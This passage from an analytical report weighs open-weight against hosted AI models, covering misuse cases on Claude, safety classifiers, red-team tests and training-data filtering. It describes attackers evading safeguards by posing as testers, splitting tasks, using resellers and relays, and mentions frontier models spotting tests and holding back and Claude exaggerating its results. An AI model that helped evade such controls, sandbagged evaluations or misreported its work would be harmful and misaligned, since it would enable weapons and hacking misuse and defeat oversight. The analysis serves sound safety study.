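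Özcan and colleagues show what happens when each company sets its own standard. In 2025, Anthropic flagged Claude Opus 4 as a possible source of help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons and kept it closed. DeepSeek then published an update to R1 that scored higher on general benchmarks. The public had no common measure of the two models' risks and could not tell from these scores which was more dangerous, because general benchmarks do not test for help with weapons.

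Some advocates of deciding model by model want government safety institutes to write the thresholds and testing methods, because formal international standards take too long to agree. They recommend methods such as the safety case, a structured argument that links precise claims about a system to the evidence for them. But the institutes have different priorities. Singapore's concentrates on particular applications of AI, while Britain's works on frontier risks. A developer that dislikes one country's thresholds may also be able to publish its weights from another, and they will reach users everywhere.

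A published threshold does little good if outsiders can't tell whether the developer applied it. Meta released its Llama 4 models in 2025 without a public assessment against its own safety framework. DeepSeek has taken some precautions against this. Its ethics committee must have at least seven members, the teams that test models must be independent of those that manage releases, and the company must state in every future model card which risks it evaluated and why it decided to publish. But the committee is part of DeepSeek, and for L3 models the company need only record the safety margin internally, as the Chinese technology site IT之家 reports in *DeepSeek 发布开源 AI 风险管控文件*. It has not promised to publish the full analysis.

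Past disclosures give little reason to take developers' safety claims on trust. The research firm SemiAnalysis counted 857 models from nine leading Chinese AI companies and found published safety test results for about 31 of them (3.6%). Many of the 857 were presumably too weak to need much testing, so the figure overstates the problem for frontier models. Even so, outsiders have few earlier tests to compare a new claim with.

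Once the weights are public, outsiders can repeat the developer's tests and may catch an exaggeration within days, which gives the company a reason to be careful. If the model is dangerous, however, this check comes too late, so Concordia AI and Z.AI recommend giving auditors full access before release. Government testing could serve the same purpose if the testers were allowed to alter the weights and delay publication.

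### Whether a test can foresee later changes

A pre-release test measures a model against the attack methods known at the time. After release, people will find better ways to fine-tune the weights, connect them to new tools and combine them with other models. Concordia AI and Z.AI ask developers to repeat the relevant tests whenever they change a model's training, its tools or the way they release it. This works for the developer's next version. If a repeated test finds a new risk in weights that are already public, the developer can warn defenders but cannot undo the release.

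The initial results may also understate what a model can do. According to the framework, frontier models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations. A model that holds back during a test will look safer than it is. Tampering can help, since training a model directly on the dangerous task may bring out abilities it did not show when asked. But testers with a few weeks and a limited budget will not find everything that thousands of users find over several years.

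One remedy is to make the margin large enough to cover later improvements. In the Heron example, the altered model scored 47 at release and the red line was at 70, a margin of 23 points. If better tools add five points every six months, the model reaches the red line after about two years and four months. If they add ten, it takes about fourteen months. Stronger defences can extend these periods by raising the red line. If the line rises by three points every six months while tools add five, the margin shrinks by only two points each time and lasts nearly six years. The developer of a hosted model can watch these trends and tighten its controls when the margin gets too small. A developer that publishes weights has to forecast the trends before release, and nobody has shown that such forecasts are reliable.

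Comparisons between models should stay accurate longer than absolute scores. A new tool that improves Heron's hacking will probably do the same for other open-weight models, so Heron's marginal risk may change little even as its score rises. Developers can therefore be more confident in publishing a model that is less capable than those already available. They have the least evidence when a model would be the first of its kind released publicly, because the decision then depends on the absolute margin and a guess about how quickly attackers will erode it.

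## Whether hosted controls stop misuse

The developer of a hosted model can correct a mistake after launch, but only if it notices it. The case for keeping capable models closed therefore depends on evidence that developers catch serious misuse early enough to matter. Much of the published detail comes from Anthropic, an interested party, but some of it is unflattering to the company.

### An espionage campaign run through Claude

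In mid-September 2025 Anthropic found that a group was breaking into organisations with Claude Code, its programming tool. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the operation, labelled GTG-1002, to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The hackers targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies, and Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions. It estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding a weakness and preparing an attack, while a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing and approving it.

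The hackers pretended to be security professionals doing defensive tests, and their software divided each attack into small tasks that looked legitimate individually. Anthropic eventually detected them because of their sustained activity. Over the next ten days it traced the operation, banned accounts as it found them, notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities. It then improved its cyber classifiers and began prototyping systems to spot autonomous attacks earlier.

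Anthropic does not say how long the group had been using Claude by then, but it does say the deception lasted long enough for the group to launch the campaign. Anthropic could see only what the group did with Claude, so it could not tell what other models the hackers were using. It also found signs that they had handed their access to victims' networks to other teams, and banning a Claude account does not remove that access.

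The hackers broke into some organisations before they were detected, though a warning may have limited the damage. Nobody knows how many of the other targets the bans saved. Some of the attacks would probably have failed anyway, because Claude often exaggerated its findings and sometimes claimed to have obtained passwords that didn't work.

### Biological research through resellers

On 10 September 2026 Anthropic published its threat report for that month, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which describes five cases in which scientists had used Claude in ways that could support the development of biological weapons. The report does not name institutions or countries, and it does not claim that any of the scientists intended harm. Anthropic knew of no earlier case of a company publishing such evidence from its own platform.

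The first case began in May 2026, when a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application, along with every exchange connected with it. The applicants planned to use a military institute to study changes that would make a mosquito-borne virus spread more easily and evade immunity. Anthropic investigated further because of the military link and discovered a platform that gave dozens of life scientists access to Claude from countries where the company does not offer it. The platform's operators sent traffic through American servers and used a zero-retention service, which does not store prompts or answers. They also arranged for a competitor's model to answer requests that Claude would refuse.

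Anthropic banned the accounts, helped take down the relay networks, and told other AI companies and governments what it had found. The operator regained access within days, and within weeks it was developing the platform through ordinary consumer subscriptions under new identities. Claude wrote much of the code that sent biology questions to more permissive models. The virus research also continued, and Claude edited the write-ups. Anthropic doesn't say how long the platform had been running before May.

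In the second case, a researcher studying how bird flu adapts to mammals exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks. Anthropic's stronger models block this kind of work, so the researcher used Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, which belong to its weakest class. Anthropic judges that these models gave mostly clerical help with planning and data analysis. Of the five cases, this one is the best evidence that the controls work, because they reduced the quality of the help even though they did not stop the project.

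The classifiers did not stop the other three cases because they were not designed to catch that kind of work. One account belonged to a reseller with more than a dozen customers, who exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude in a few days. One of these customers had Claude Opus 5 draft a complete grant application on pox viruses in about an hour. The classifiers allowed it because the stated aim was to weaken the virus, though the same knowledge could help someone strengthen one. Two more researchers used Claude to study or redesign venoms and toxins, which have both medical and harmful uses. Anthropic had built its classifier to keep novices from making known weapons, so it mostly did not block these experts. The company eventually banned both for using Claude from unsupported regions.

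Anthropic could not establish what the research was ultimately for in any of the cases, and it could not see the laboratory work. It notes that many scientists in the Soviet Union's secret Biopreparat programme believed they were doing basic or defensive research, and a developer cannot learn the purpose of research from the conversations of someone who doesn't know it. Anthropic concludes that classifiers cannot reliably identify intent in highly technical fields, and that the only safe way to offer the most advanced biological capabilities is through programmes for trusted users.

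### How well classifiers perform

A company can tolerate interrupting only a small share of harmless requests. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) explains that a key measure of a monitor is therefore its catch rate at a chosen false-positive rate, which is the share of harmful activity it catches when developers have set it to stop, say, one harmless request in a thousand.

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe Anthropic's filters against help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. All of them work at Anthropic. Their newest system checks an answer together with the question while the model is still writing, because some answers look innocent on their own. To save money, it first applies a "probe", a small calculation on the activations that the model has already produced. At each token the probe computes

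*p*(harmful) = σ(*W*·ψ + *b*),

where ψ is the list of activations, training sets *W* and *b*, and σ converts the result to a number between 0 and 1. When the probe's score passes a threshold, which happens for about 5.5% of traffic, a separate classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5 also scores the exchange. The system then decides on a weighted sum, 0.55 times the probe's raw score plus 0.45 times the classifier's.

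Anthropic had testers look for a single approach that would get detailed answers to eight forbidden questions. A "high-risk vulnerability" was an attack that got answers to more than five of them with at least half the relevant detail an unprotected model would give. The table compares four versions of the filters.

| Version | Testers' attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per 1,000 attempts | Ordinary traffic refused | Computing cost (previous version = 100) |
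|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous version, which checks questions and answers separately | 695,000 | 13 | 0.019 | 0.073% | 100 |
| Question and answer checked together | 226,000 | 2 | 0.009 | 0.038% | 150 |
| The same in two stages, with a cheap classifier first | 569,000 | 5 | 0.009 | 0.036% | 28 |
| Two stages, with the probe first | 198,000 | 1 | 0.005 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

The testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the last version, and none found an attack that got it to answer all eight questions at that level of detail. The result is encouraging but rests on few events. If that version were no better than the previous one, and every attempt had the same chance of success, luck alone would produce a gap at least this favourable about one time in seven.

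The cost figures compare the filters with one another, so 3.5 does not mean that the filter adds 3.5% to the cost of running Claude. An earlier published version added 23% to computing costs and refused 0.38% of traffic, which made it hard to use commercially. The refusal figure for the newest version comes from running the filter in the background for a month on real requests to Claude Sonnet 4.5. It flagged one request in 2,000, and some of those may have been dangerous, so false refusals could make up at most 0.05% of all traffic. They probably affect mainly scientists, however, because the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the other classifiers did.

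The 0.05% figure does not measure how many dangerous requests the filter catches. The paper's closest measure of that is a test on about 7,000 recorded exchanges in which testers had sought harmful information. With the probe set to refuse 0.1% of a public collection of ordinary chats, about 1.4% of the attempts succeeded. Because the attempts were recorded, the test does not measure how often live attackers would succeed after adapting to the filter.

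Outside experts have continued to find ways around the safeguards of closed models, including universal ones for the two-stage version in the third row, though this took substantial effort. Getting past a filter can also make the model less useful. Cunningham and colleagues tested two attacks that reduced Claude Opus 4's accuracy on a hard science exam from 74.2% to 32.3% in one case and 49% in the other. They expect attackers to find others that degrade the answers less.

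Even a very good filter leaves a lot for people to sort through. Suppose a company's service handles 10 million requests a day, ten of them dangerous, and its filter catches 95% of those ten while flagging 0.05% of all requests. The filter will raise about 5,000 flags a day, and only about one in 500 will be for a dangerous request. The company therefore has to look for patterns over time.

### Harm before detection and misuse in pieces

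Looking for patterns takes time, and some attacks are very fast. In one criminal operation in Anthropic's September report, the hackers went from first access to bulk data theft within hours. Members of the same criminal network used a key stolen from one company's software supplier to reach an AI service for about three weeks while they attacked other organisations. Requests made with a stolen key appear to come from a legitimate customer.

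Splitting up the work also helps attackers. Claude refused nine out of ten of an Iranian group's direct, plainly malicious requests, but the safeguards were less consistent when the group later divided the job among smaller sessions. A cell in Yemen that was developing guided weapons also split up its work. Before Anthropic shut down its accounts, the cell test-fired a rocket, apparently without success, and built simulation software that runs offline without Claude. A surveillance system that a consultant designed with Claude's help for Mali's intelligence service also runs on local models, so banning his account could not disable it.

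When an operation uses several services, each developer sees only its own part. The virus researchers' platform sent some questions to one of Anthropic's competitors, and a network of fake dating apps used Claude for conversation and other companies' models for pictures and suggested replies. Anthropic shared information with the other companies in both cases, but could do so only after discovering the operations. The resellers that create fake accounts for such customers also supply companies that do distillation.

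Anthropic found no misuse of its Fable or Mythos models in the operations it reported, apart from one case of distillation. Strong safeguards may explain this. But the public had access to Fable for only about two months of the period the report covers, and an attacker may have used it without Anthropic noticing.

### Why the detection rate is unknown

A developer's detection rate is the share of misuse campaigns on its service that it catches. Developers publish some of the campaigns they catch, but nobody knows how many take place. Five published biological cases would represent a detection rate of 83% if there had been six in all, and 1% if there had been 500. An increase in detections is also ambiguous, since it could come from better monitoring or more misuse.

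The count also depends on how hard the developer looks. When Anthropic searched 30 days of activity linked to hostile states' institutions, it found roughly 35 separate research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, but some could have had harmful uses. The public learns of such findings only if a developer looks for them and chooses to publish them. Anthropic describes its published cases as the most notable and novel ones, so they help readers learn what attackers do but are not a representative sample of misuse.

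A developer could estimate its detection rate directly with seeded tests, in which hired outsiders run simulated misuse campaigns on the live service without the monitoring team's knowledge. If the team caught 45 out of 60, its estimated detection rate for that kind of campaign would be 75%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 63% to 84%. The testers would have to imitate real attackers well, including their use of resellers and stolen accounts. Anthropic's classifier tests do part of this by measuring whether someone can get a forbidden answer, but they don't measure whether the monitoring team would notice a month of suspicious activity.

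Outside auditors could look for misuse that the developer missed by examining accounts it had not flagged. A random sample would rarely be large enough. If one account in 100,000 is involved in serious misuse, a sample of 10,000 has only about a 10% chance of including any such account. Auditors would have to concentrate on accounts with some warning sign, such as traffic from a known relay, and correct their estimate for that selection.

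A third source is records from outside the AI companies. Suppose investigators of real break-ins identify 30 campaigns that used a certain developer's model, and the developer had already caught 12 of them. That suggests a detection rate of 40%. If the developer caught 40 campaigns in total that year, there were probably about 100. This method assumes that the investigators and the developer find campaigns independently. But both are more likely to notice clumsy attackers, so the real rate would probably be below 40%.

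None of this is technically difficult, but it requires cooperation from companies that might not like the results. In June, Anthropic (2026) proposed in its *Advanced AI Framework* that governments require frontier developers to engage external evaluators and disclose incidents on an ongoing basis. These disclosures would improve the count of *D*. To estimate *N*, the evaluators would also need permission to test the monitoring and examine traffic the company had considered harmless.

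### Privacy and traffic that the developer cannot read

Anthropic's 30-day retention rule, introduced in June 2026, lets the company connect requests that look harmless individually. Anthropic's *Covered Models* states that the rule covers Fable and Mythos on every cloud service that offers them. Amazon's Bedrock service stores nothing by default, so its customers had to turn on data sharing to use Fable 5 (InfoQ, 2026). Business Today's *Zero retention vs data logs* quotes a risk report in which Anthropic predicted that the rule would be unpopular and might hurt its business, but called it essential for detecting attacks that span several requests.

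Some large customers did limit their use of Anthropic's models. According to Global Security Mag's *Palantir, Nvidia and Booz Allen restrict AI models over data security concerns*, Nvidia used its own models instead of Anthropic's for its most sensitive projects. Booz Allen, a government contractor, barred staff from using Anthropic's commercial model for cybersecurity work on proprietary software. John Strand, who owns a security firm, thought the complaints were overblown. He suggested that anyone whose data is too sensitive to be kept in a log for 30 days should run an open-weight model on their own machines, as his firm does. If many companies take that advice, stricter monitoring of closed models will move some legitimate work to models that no developer monitors.

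Ordinary users have less bargaining power. Researchers at Stanford compared the privacy policies of six American AI companies and found that all six used people's conversations for training. They also found long retention periods and unclear documents (Stanford University, *Study exposes privacy risks of AI chatbot conversations*, 2025). Storing chats to detect misuse serves a different purpose from training on them, but a user who cannot understand the policy cannot tell which is happening. False alarms also hurt legitimate users, as when closed models refused to help Hugging Face's investigators.

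In November 2026 Anthropic began offering a compromise, which its *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* had announced in September as a way to combine the privacy of zero retention with monitoring for misuse. Business customers still have to keep 30 days of data, but they can store it in their own cloud accounts and hold the encryption keys. Metz's *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI* describes occasional 15-minute scans of the stored data by Anthropic software that the cloud service runs. If a scan finds something suspicious, the customer receives the details. Anthropic learns that there was an alert but cannot read the conversations behind it.

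On Amazon Bedrock and in Google-managed deployments, the cloud company runs the safeguards and keeps the data within its systems, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (2026). The customer's security staff must investigate the alerts. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* (2026) adds that Anthropic has not disclosed how long a period of traffic the software examines at once, so outsiders cannot judge how slowly an attacker would have to work to avoid detection.

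OpenAI has gone further towards privacy. Business Standard's *AI firms sharpen privacy pitch as enterprises demand control over data* reports that OpenAI offers zero data retention to eligible business customers and has developed automated checks that look for misuse across related requests and send the company only a limited signal about its type. Metz reports that OpenAI is also testing a method that would hide prompts and answers from the company while its model processes them.

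Under these arrangements, a developer no longer sees all use of its model. It relies on software to check the traffic and on someone else to act on most of what the software finds. This should work well against a thief using a key stolen from a bank, or an agent that exceeds its instructions, because the bank wants to know about the problem, but it works badly when the customer is misusing the model or reselling access to people who do. After the May bans, users of the virus researchers' platform continued to reach Claude through zero-retention partners. Anthropic's real-time classifiers still apply to zero-retention traffic, but without stored conversations it is much harder to find misuse that isn't apparent from any single request.

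The 30-day rule also does not cover some capable models. Engadget's *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use* reports that Anthropic did not apply it to the latest version of Opus, although the reseller's customer had used an Opus model to draft the pox virus application.

### Which attackers the controls stop

The evidence that hosted controls stop misuse is strongest for novices who want help with a known biological or chemical weapon. Anthropic designed its classifiers to stop them, and a novice is unlikely to do better than motivated testers who failed over 1,700 hours of testing. Most of this evidence comes from Anthropic. It applies only where the classifiers are running, and for eleven months they did not run on conversations by the company's contractors.

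Nobody knows how much hosted controls protect against ordinary criminals. Bans slow criminals down and take away their accounts, and investigators can warn victims, which nobody could do if the criminals ran a private copy of the model. But a criminal who needs only a few hours may finish before anyone reviews the logs.

State-backed groups and professional resellers can replace accounts, split work among services and wait. The controls slowed some of them but did not keep them out, and one company's refusals had less effect when resellers could send the same question to another company's more permissive model. The controls also confined the bird flu researcher to weaker models. These limits are still better than unrestricted use of the best models.

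Hosted controls offer the least protection against experts whose harmful work would look the same as legitimate research. Trusted-user programmes may help, but they will also get applicants like the virus researchers with the military link. Those researchers were working scientists, and checking their identities would not have revealed what they meant to do with the virus.

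## Whether safeguards can survive release

A model that has never learned how viruses adapt to new hosts is of little use to anyone who wants to alter a virus, whatever their intent, and this would still be true after its developer published the weights. The case for keeping capable models closed rests partly on the premise that nothing else can yet replace developer-side controls. If developers could build enough protection into the weights, that premise would be false, and they could publish some models that they now have to host.

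### Refusal and ignorance

Refusal training leaves a model's knowledge in place because it comes after pretraining. In that long first phase, the model learns nearly everything it knows from trillions of tokens of text, some of it about pathogens or software flaws. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes earlier research that describes the effect of fine-tuning as a "wrapper" around abilities that remain underneath.

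If a model never learned the dangerous material, an attacker can't recover it by removing the model's refusals. Undoing a refusal only requires changing the model's behavior, and a few examples may be enough. Teaching the model virology takes a good collection of specialist texts and enough expertise to choose them. Honest operators benefit too, because the ordinary fine-tuning that can accidentally weaken a model's refusals won't teach it how to make a pathogen spread.

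### Filtering the training data

O'Brien and colleagues, who work mainly at the research group EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute, tested this idea by training several models from scratch. Each had 6.9 billion weights and was trained on 550 billion tokens. The researchers varied how much text about biological threats they removed from the training data.

The filter had two stages. The first checked each document against a list of keywords drawn from about 24,000 papers on biology with both harmless and harmful uses. More than 90% passed. The strict version removed all the others, which made up 8.4% of documents in the main phase of training and 9.4% in a shorter final phase. In the milder version, a small classifier checked the flagged documents from the final phase and restored the harmless ones, so only 5% of that phase's documents were removed. The filtering took less than 1%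 of the computing power used to train the model.

The researchers tested the models with a multiple-choice exam on biology that is related to weapons but harmless in itself. Always choosing the longest of the four answers scores 46% on this exam, so they dropped questions that other models could answer from the choices alone, and added a harder test in which the model rates each answer separately. The filtered models did no better than chance on the harder test, but about as well as the unfiltered model on general knowledge.

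The researchers then attacked their own models by training them on 305 million tokens of the missing biology. The filtered models still showed substantial resistance after about 10,000 steps, each a small adjustment of the weights. In a talk a few months later, *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, Casper (2025) estimated that filtering had improved tamper resistance about tenfold over methods applied after pretraining, which resist tampering for "a few dozen, maybe a couple hundred at best" steps. Further training on harmless encyclopedia text did not restore the missing knowledge either, though it quickly disabled the best of the rival methods.

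The attack's ten thousand steps took only about 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 chips, and Casper and colleagues note that attacks of this kind may cost only tens of dollars. O'Brien and colleagues expect good training data to be the greater obstacle, since the exam and its accompanying texts cost over 200,000 dollars to produce. A state laboratory already has the literature, as do working virologists like those who reached Claude through resellers, but a novice would not know what to collect. Filtering therefore protects best against novices, as Anthropic's hosted classifiers do, and it would continue to do so after release.

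The main weakness of filtering is that a model can still use information it has just been given. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models answered them well when given the relevant abstract. Adding a second safeguard, circuit breaking (described below), stopped the models from using the abstract, but no defence survived an attack that combined further training with supplied texts. The researchers point out that someone who can find the right paper may not gain much from a model that only repeats its contents. Casper and colleagues are less sure, because human experts search specialist literature better than novices do. They know of no test of whether a large model that lacks the background knowledge is also worse at research.

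These results come from models about 400 times smaller than Kimi K3 that had not had the training that turns a model into a chatbot. Larger models might infer missing facts from the remaining data, or learn them from fewer examples. Casper and colleagues also report that one implementation of filtering was ineffective in the worst-case tests of gpt-oss, and they suspect that the details of the filter matter a great deal.

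Filtering also does little to change a model's attitudes, so a filtered model could still write a fraudster's emails. In two studies, filtering out toxic and generally harmful text sometimes made models easier to trick. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge, which comes from a small share of documents, but not for tendencies such as rudeness or willingness to help with a crime, which require no rare facts.

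### Unlearning and tamper-resistant training

Filtering has to happen before or during training, so a developer with a finished model would have to retrain it from scratch. Unlearning methods try to remove knowledge from the finished model. Circuit breaking, one of the strongest, trains the model so that dangerous text produces activations unrelated to the original ones, while activations for harmless text stay the same. The model can then no longer process the dangerous subject coherently. Tamper-resistant training simulates an attacker's fine-tuning during training and adjusts the weights so that such attacks progress slowly.

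Neither approach has worked well so far. The inventors of these methods often report that a model withstood hostile training on thousands of examples. When other researchers attack the same models, according to Casper and colleagues, the best resist for only several hundred training steps. The more resistant models also tend to lose general knowledge and fluency. One likely reason the methods fail against outside attacks is that inventors train their models against only a few kinds of attack, and an attacker can choose another. Casper and colleagues also raise the possibility that later training can never alter some of what a model has learned.

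O'Brien and colleagues also tried teaching the models false biology. They had Claude rewrite the specialist papers to include errors, then mixed the results into the final phase of training. This worked no better than filtering alone and often raised the models' exam scores, perhaps because the false papers taught them enough vocabulary to guess.

In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel acknowledge such problems but think it is far too early to give up on these methods, and want the companies that publish weights to pay for better ones. There was little sign of that in 2025. Casper and colleagues reviewed the documentation for ten of that year's most downloaded model families. Six families' documentation mentioned choosing training data for safety, and none mentioned tamper-resistant training, though some developers may have used it without reporting it.

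### Removable modules

Filtering training data withholds the removed knowledge from every user, including vaccine researchers. A developer that wanted to publish a safe version and keep a knowledgeable one for vetted customers would have to pay for two training runs, or more if it wanted to control several subjects separately. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) propose a way to get all the versions from one run in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*. Most of them work at AE Studio, a technology company, and two work at Anthropic. Amodei cited this work in July 2026 as a possible route to safer open-weight models.

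Their method, GRAM, adds small blocks to each layer of the network beside the large core block. In the main experiment there were four, for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp, a little-used programming language that stood in for a company's private code. The output of a layer is

*h*_out = *E*₁(*h*_in) + Σ *m*ᵢ*E*ᵢ(*h*_in),

where *E*₁ is the core, the other *E*ᵢ are the added blocks, and each *m*ᵢ is 1 if that block is switched on and 0 if it is off. When the training text is about virology, the core and the virology block both run. Training always adjusts the virology block but adjusts the core only half the time, so most of the specialist knowledge collects in the block. On ordinary text, training adjusts the core, sometimes with a random block switched on, so that the core learns to work with or without it. Deleting the virology block then removes most of what the model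 learned about virology.

The researchers measured the result with a "compute ratio", the fraction of its training that an ordinary model needed to predict virology text as well as the altered model does. A ratio of 1 means nothing is missing, and 0.6 means the altered model does as well as the ordinary one did 60% of the way through training. In a model with 800 million weights, GRAM came close to separately filtered models on both the subjects it kept and those it removed, using a fifth of the training compute. A method that unlearned the subjects after training looked effective until the researchers fine-tuned the model, which restored most of the lost knowledge.

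GRAM did better than filtering when the labels on the training text were incomplete, as they would be for text gathered from the internet. With half of the text unlabelled, the ratio on removed subjects was 0.60 for GRAM and 0.85 for filtering, which left the unlabelled virology in the training data. GRAM trains every block on unlabelled text, and the researchers think that specialist material tends to settle in the block that already deals with that subject.

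A ratio of 0.60 means the model still knows a good deal about the removed subjects, though part of what it retains is probably general command of the language. In experiments with models from 50 million to 5 billion weights, the loss on removed subjects grew with model size, which is encouraging for larger models. But Kimi K3 is more than 500 times larger than the largest of these, and nobody knows whether the separation would survive the later training that makes a model follow instructions. The simulated attacker was also weak, since it had only about half a million tokens of text, while O'Brien and colleagues used 600 times as much.

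Roland and colleagues suggest that developers could delete the dangerous blocks before publishing a model. A developer could then offer the complete version to approved users on its own servers, but it would still have to guard the deleted blocks. In the 800-million-weight model, each set of blocks has about 6% as many weights as the whole model, and switching a set back on fully restores the ability. Anyone who stole the virology blocks could presumably add them to any public copy.

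### Why biology is easier to leave out than hacking

Both methods depend on identifying which text teaches the dangerous ability. This is fairly practical in biology, because the knowledge that makes a pathogen more dangerous appears mostly in specialist papers, and a model trained without them can still explain photosynthesis or a blood test. Casper and colleagues conclude from the research so far that filtering out a whole scientific field gives more durable protection than filtering out a narrow topic within one.

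Hacking has no such boundary. To break into a program, a model has to read code, notice where it goes wrong and write more code, all of which it learns from ordinary programming. Defenders need the same skills until late in their work, since an engineer has to find a flaw before repairing it and may have to show that it can be exploited before anyone agrees to fix it. Casper and colleagues list attack and defence in computer security as an example of abilities so intertwined that filtering may not separate them. Roland and colleagues removed a cybersecurity block, but they measured how well the model predicted research papers on the subject. A model could get worse at predicting those papers and still be good at finding bugs.

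A lack of data is also less of an obstacle to restoring hacking ability. A program can test a model's attempts against practice software and immediately record which ones worked, and those results can be used as training data. In biology, this feedback comes from laboratory work, which is slow and requires skill. Filtering out hacking texts may therefore delay an attacker less than filtering out virology.

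### Hy4 and Kimi K3.1 Pro

Two Chinese developers tried filtering their training data anyway in late 2026. Tencent launched Hy4 on 4 November after removing training material on exploit development, reverse engineering and penetration testing, according to Reuters' *Tencent rolls out AI model trained with limited cybersecurity data*. It kept material on finding and repairing flaws. Offensive and defensive material is hard to separate, because defenders also use reverse engineering to work out what a virus does and hire penetration testers to check their own networks.

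Sunil and Baptista report for Reuters that Tencent's security specialists found no sign that Hy4 posed a higher risk of helping users break into software, and that the company's tests found the model could not meaningfully help with harmful biological experiments. Tencent promised to publish the weights and a report on its safety testing later, but until both are available, outsiders have only the company's summary.

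Moonshot has given more detail about Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it launched in October and released as open weights in early November. The company removed hacking material and kept general coding skills. The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* reports that the released model scored 81.0% on Moonshot's own test of finding and exploiting software flaws, while a similar version without the removals scored 90.5%. The removals doubled the model's failures, but it still solved about nine problems for every ten the other version solved. The released model also did better than Kimi K3.

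Moonshot said it aimed to avoid publishing weights that would advance the frontier of hacking ability, which is a more modest goal than making the model harmless. The scores it published for several models, reproduced in IT之家's *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*, are consistent with that aim.

| Test | Kimi K3.1 Pro | GLM-5.3 (open-weight) | Claude Fable 5.1 | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
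|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | 74.7 | 54.4 | 83.0 | 91.0 | 100 |
| ExploitGym | 20.7 | 15.0 | 30.4 | 34.5 | 42.4 |

The American models ran with a fallback, so a weaker model may have answered some of the requests that their safeguards blocked. Even so, K3.1 Pro trails all three of them, though it is well ahead of GLM-5.3. On Moonshot's internal test, a recent DeepSeek model scored 85.7%, slightly more than K3.1 Pro. Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench in a July test by NIST, the American agency that includes CAISI. The two testers may have set up the benchmark differently, but K3.1 Pro's lead over Kimi K3 is large enough to suggest that three months of other improvements added far more hacking ability than the filter removed.

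All the scores for the filtered models come from their developers. The Indian Express noted at the launch of K3.1 Pro that nobody had independently verified Moonshot's scores. Arena, a company that ranks models by how they perform for real users, placed K3.1 Pro first among open-weight models in its agent ranking, but that ranking measures usefulness, not danger. British and American government testers examined Kimi K3 before its weights came out, and similar tests of its successor would show whether the reduction is real.

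The reported results for both models describe them as released, not after further training, so they would not show whether the reduction in hacking ability lasts. There are reasons to expect Moonshot's reduction to be fairly shallow. O'Brien and colleagues filtered data from the start of pretraining, while The News International's *Moonshot AI restricts open-weight hacking ability in new Kimi model* reports that Moonshot removed the material from mid-training and from reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from its successes. IT之家 reports that K3.1 Pro is built on Kimi K3, so it presumably inherited what K3 had learned about hacking.

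The version without removals scored 90.5%, which gives testers an unusually good point of comparison. If a few hundred steps of further training brought K3.1 Pro close to that score, the filter would have offered little more protection than a trained refusal. If it took many thousands, Moonshot would have shown that filtering can work for hacking too. Retraining a model of this size requires a lot of hardware, which rules out most individuals but not a state agency or a well-funded criminal group.

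Berliner Zeitung's *Tencent Hy4* reports a warning from security experts that users can remove the protections built into open models. Users can certainly remove refusals, but knowledge left out of training is harder to restore. If Tencent filtered its training data early and thoroughly, Hy4's protections might be harder to remove than K3.1 Pro's. Xiaojian Li, founder of the safety firm Fangcun AI, told Ding and Anderson that removing offensive material from training is "a good balance between cost and effectiveness, but it's not perfect".

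### How common modified models are

In November 2025 Casper counted about 7,000 models on Hugging Face that people had explicitly fine-tuned to have no safeguards. He searched for the labels their makers use, so the count is easy to repeat but rough. It leaves out unlabeled models and copies on other sites, includes many variants of the same few originals, and is now a year old. Özcan and colleagues write that users had made hundreds of versions of gpt-oss without safeguards within months of its release.

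The number of modified models matters less than their quality and how many people use them. One good modified version of a capable model is enough if someone shares it, because anyone can then download it. Measuring tamper resistance by the hours or dollars needed to remove a safeguard can therefore overstate the protection. If removal costs $10,000 and 1,000 people download the result, that is $10 per person. Resistance helps most when removal costs more than anyone who would share the result is willing to pay.

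### Hosts, hubs, licences and tracing

Once a model's weights are public, other companies can still make it harder to use in some ways. The table lists which users each obstacle affects.

| Control | Users it reaches | Users it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Filters, logs and bans at a hosting service | People who use an open-weight model through that service | People with their own or rented chips, and customers who move to a laxer host |
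| Removal or restricted downloads at a model hub | Casual users, and software that fetches models automatically | People who have a copy or know another site |
| Licence terms | Companies with a name and income to protect | Criminals, anonymous users and foreign governments |
| Tracing of altered copies | People who publish or sell an altered model | People who use one in private |

Hosting services become more important as models grow. Few people can run a model as large as Kimi K3.1 Pro at home, so most individuals will use it through a host that could watch for misuse. But the host has to be willing to do so, and strict checks send customers to competitors. A company that rents out only the hardware may know nothing about the model running on it.

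Platforms like Hugging Face struggle to identify models that break their content policies because they host so many models and testing each one is expensive, according to Casper and colleagues. Developers also distribute their models widely from the start. Tencent's page *Hy4 Preview* lists weights for an early version of Hy4 on Hugging Face and three other sites, so removing them would require four separate decisions. Özcan and colleagues suggest that some weights might in future be available only to verified users for approved purposes. That would control the first download, but not what a verified user does with the file, as Meta found when the first Llama leaked.

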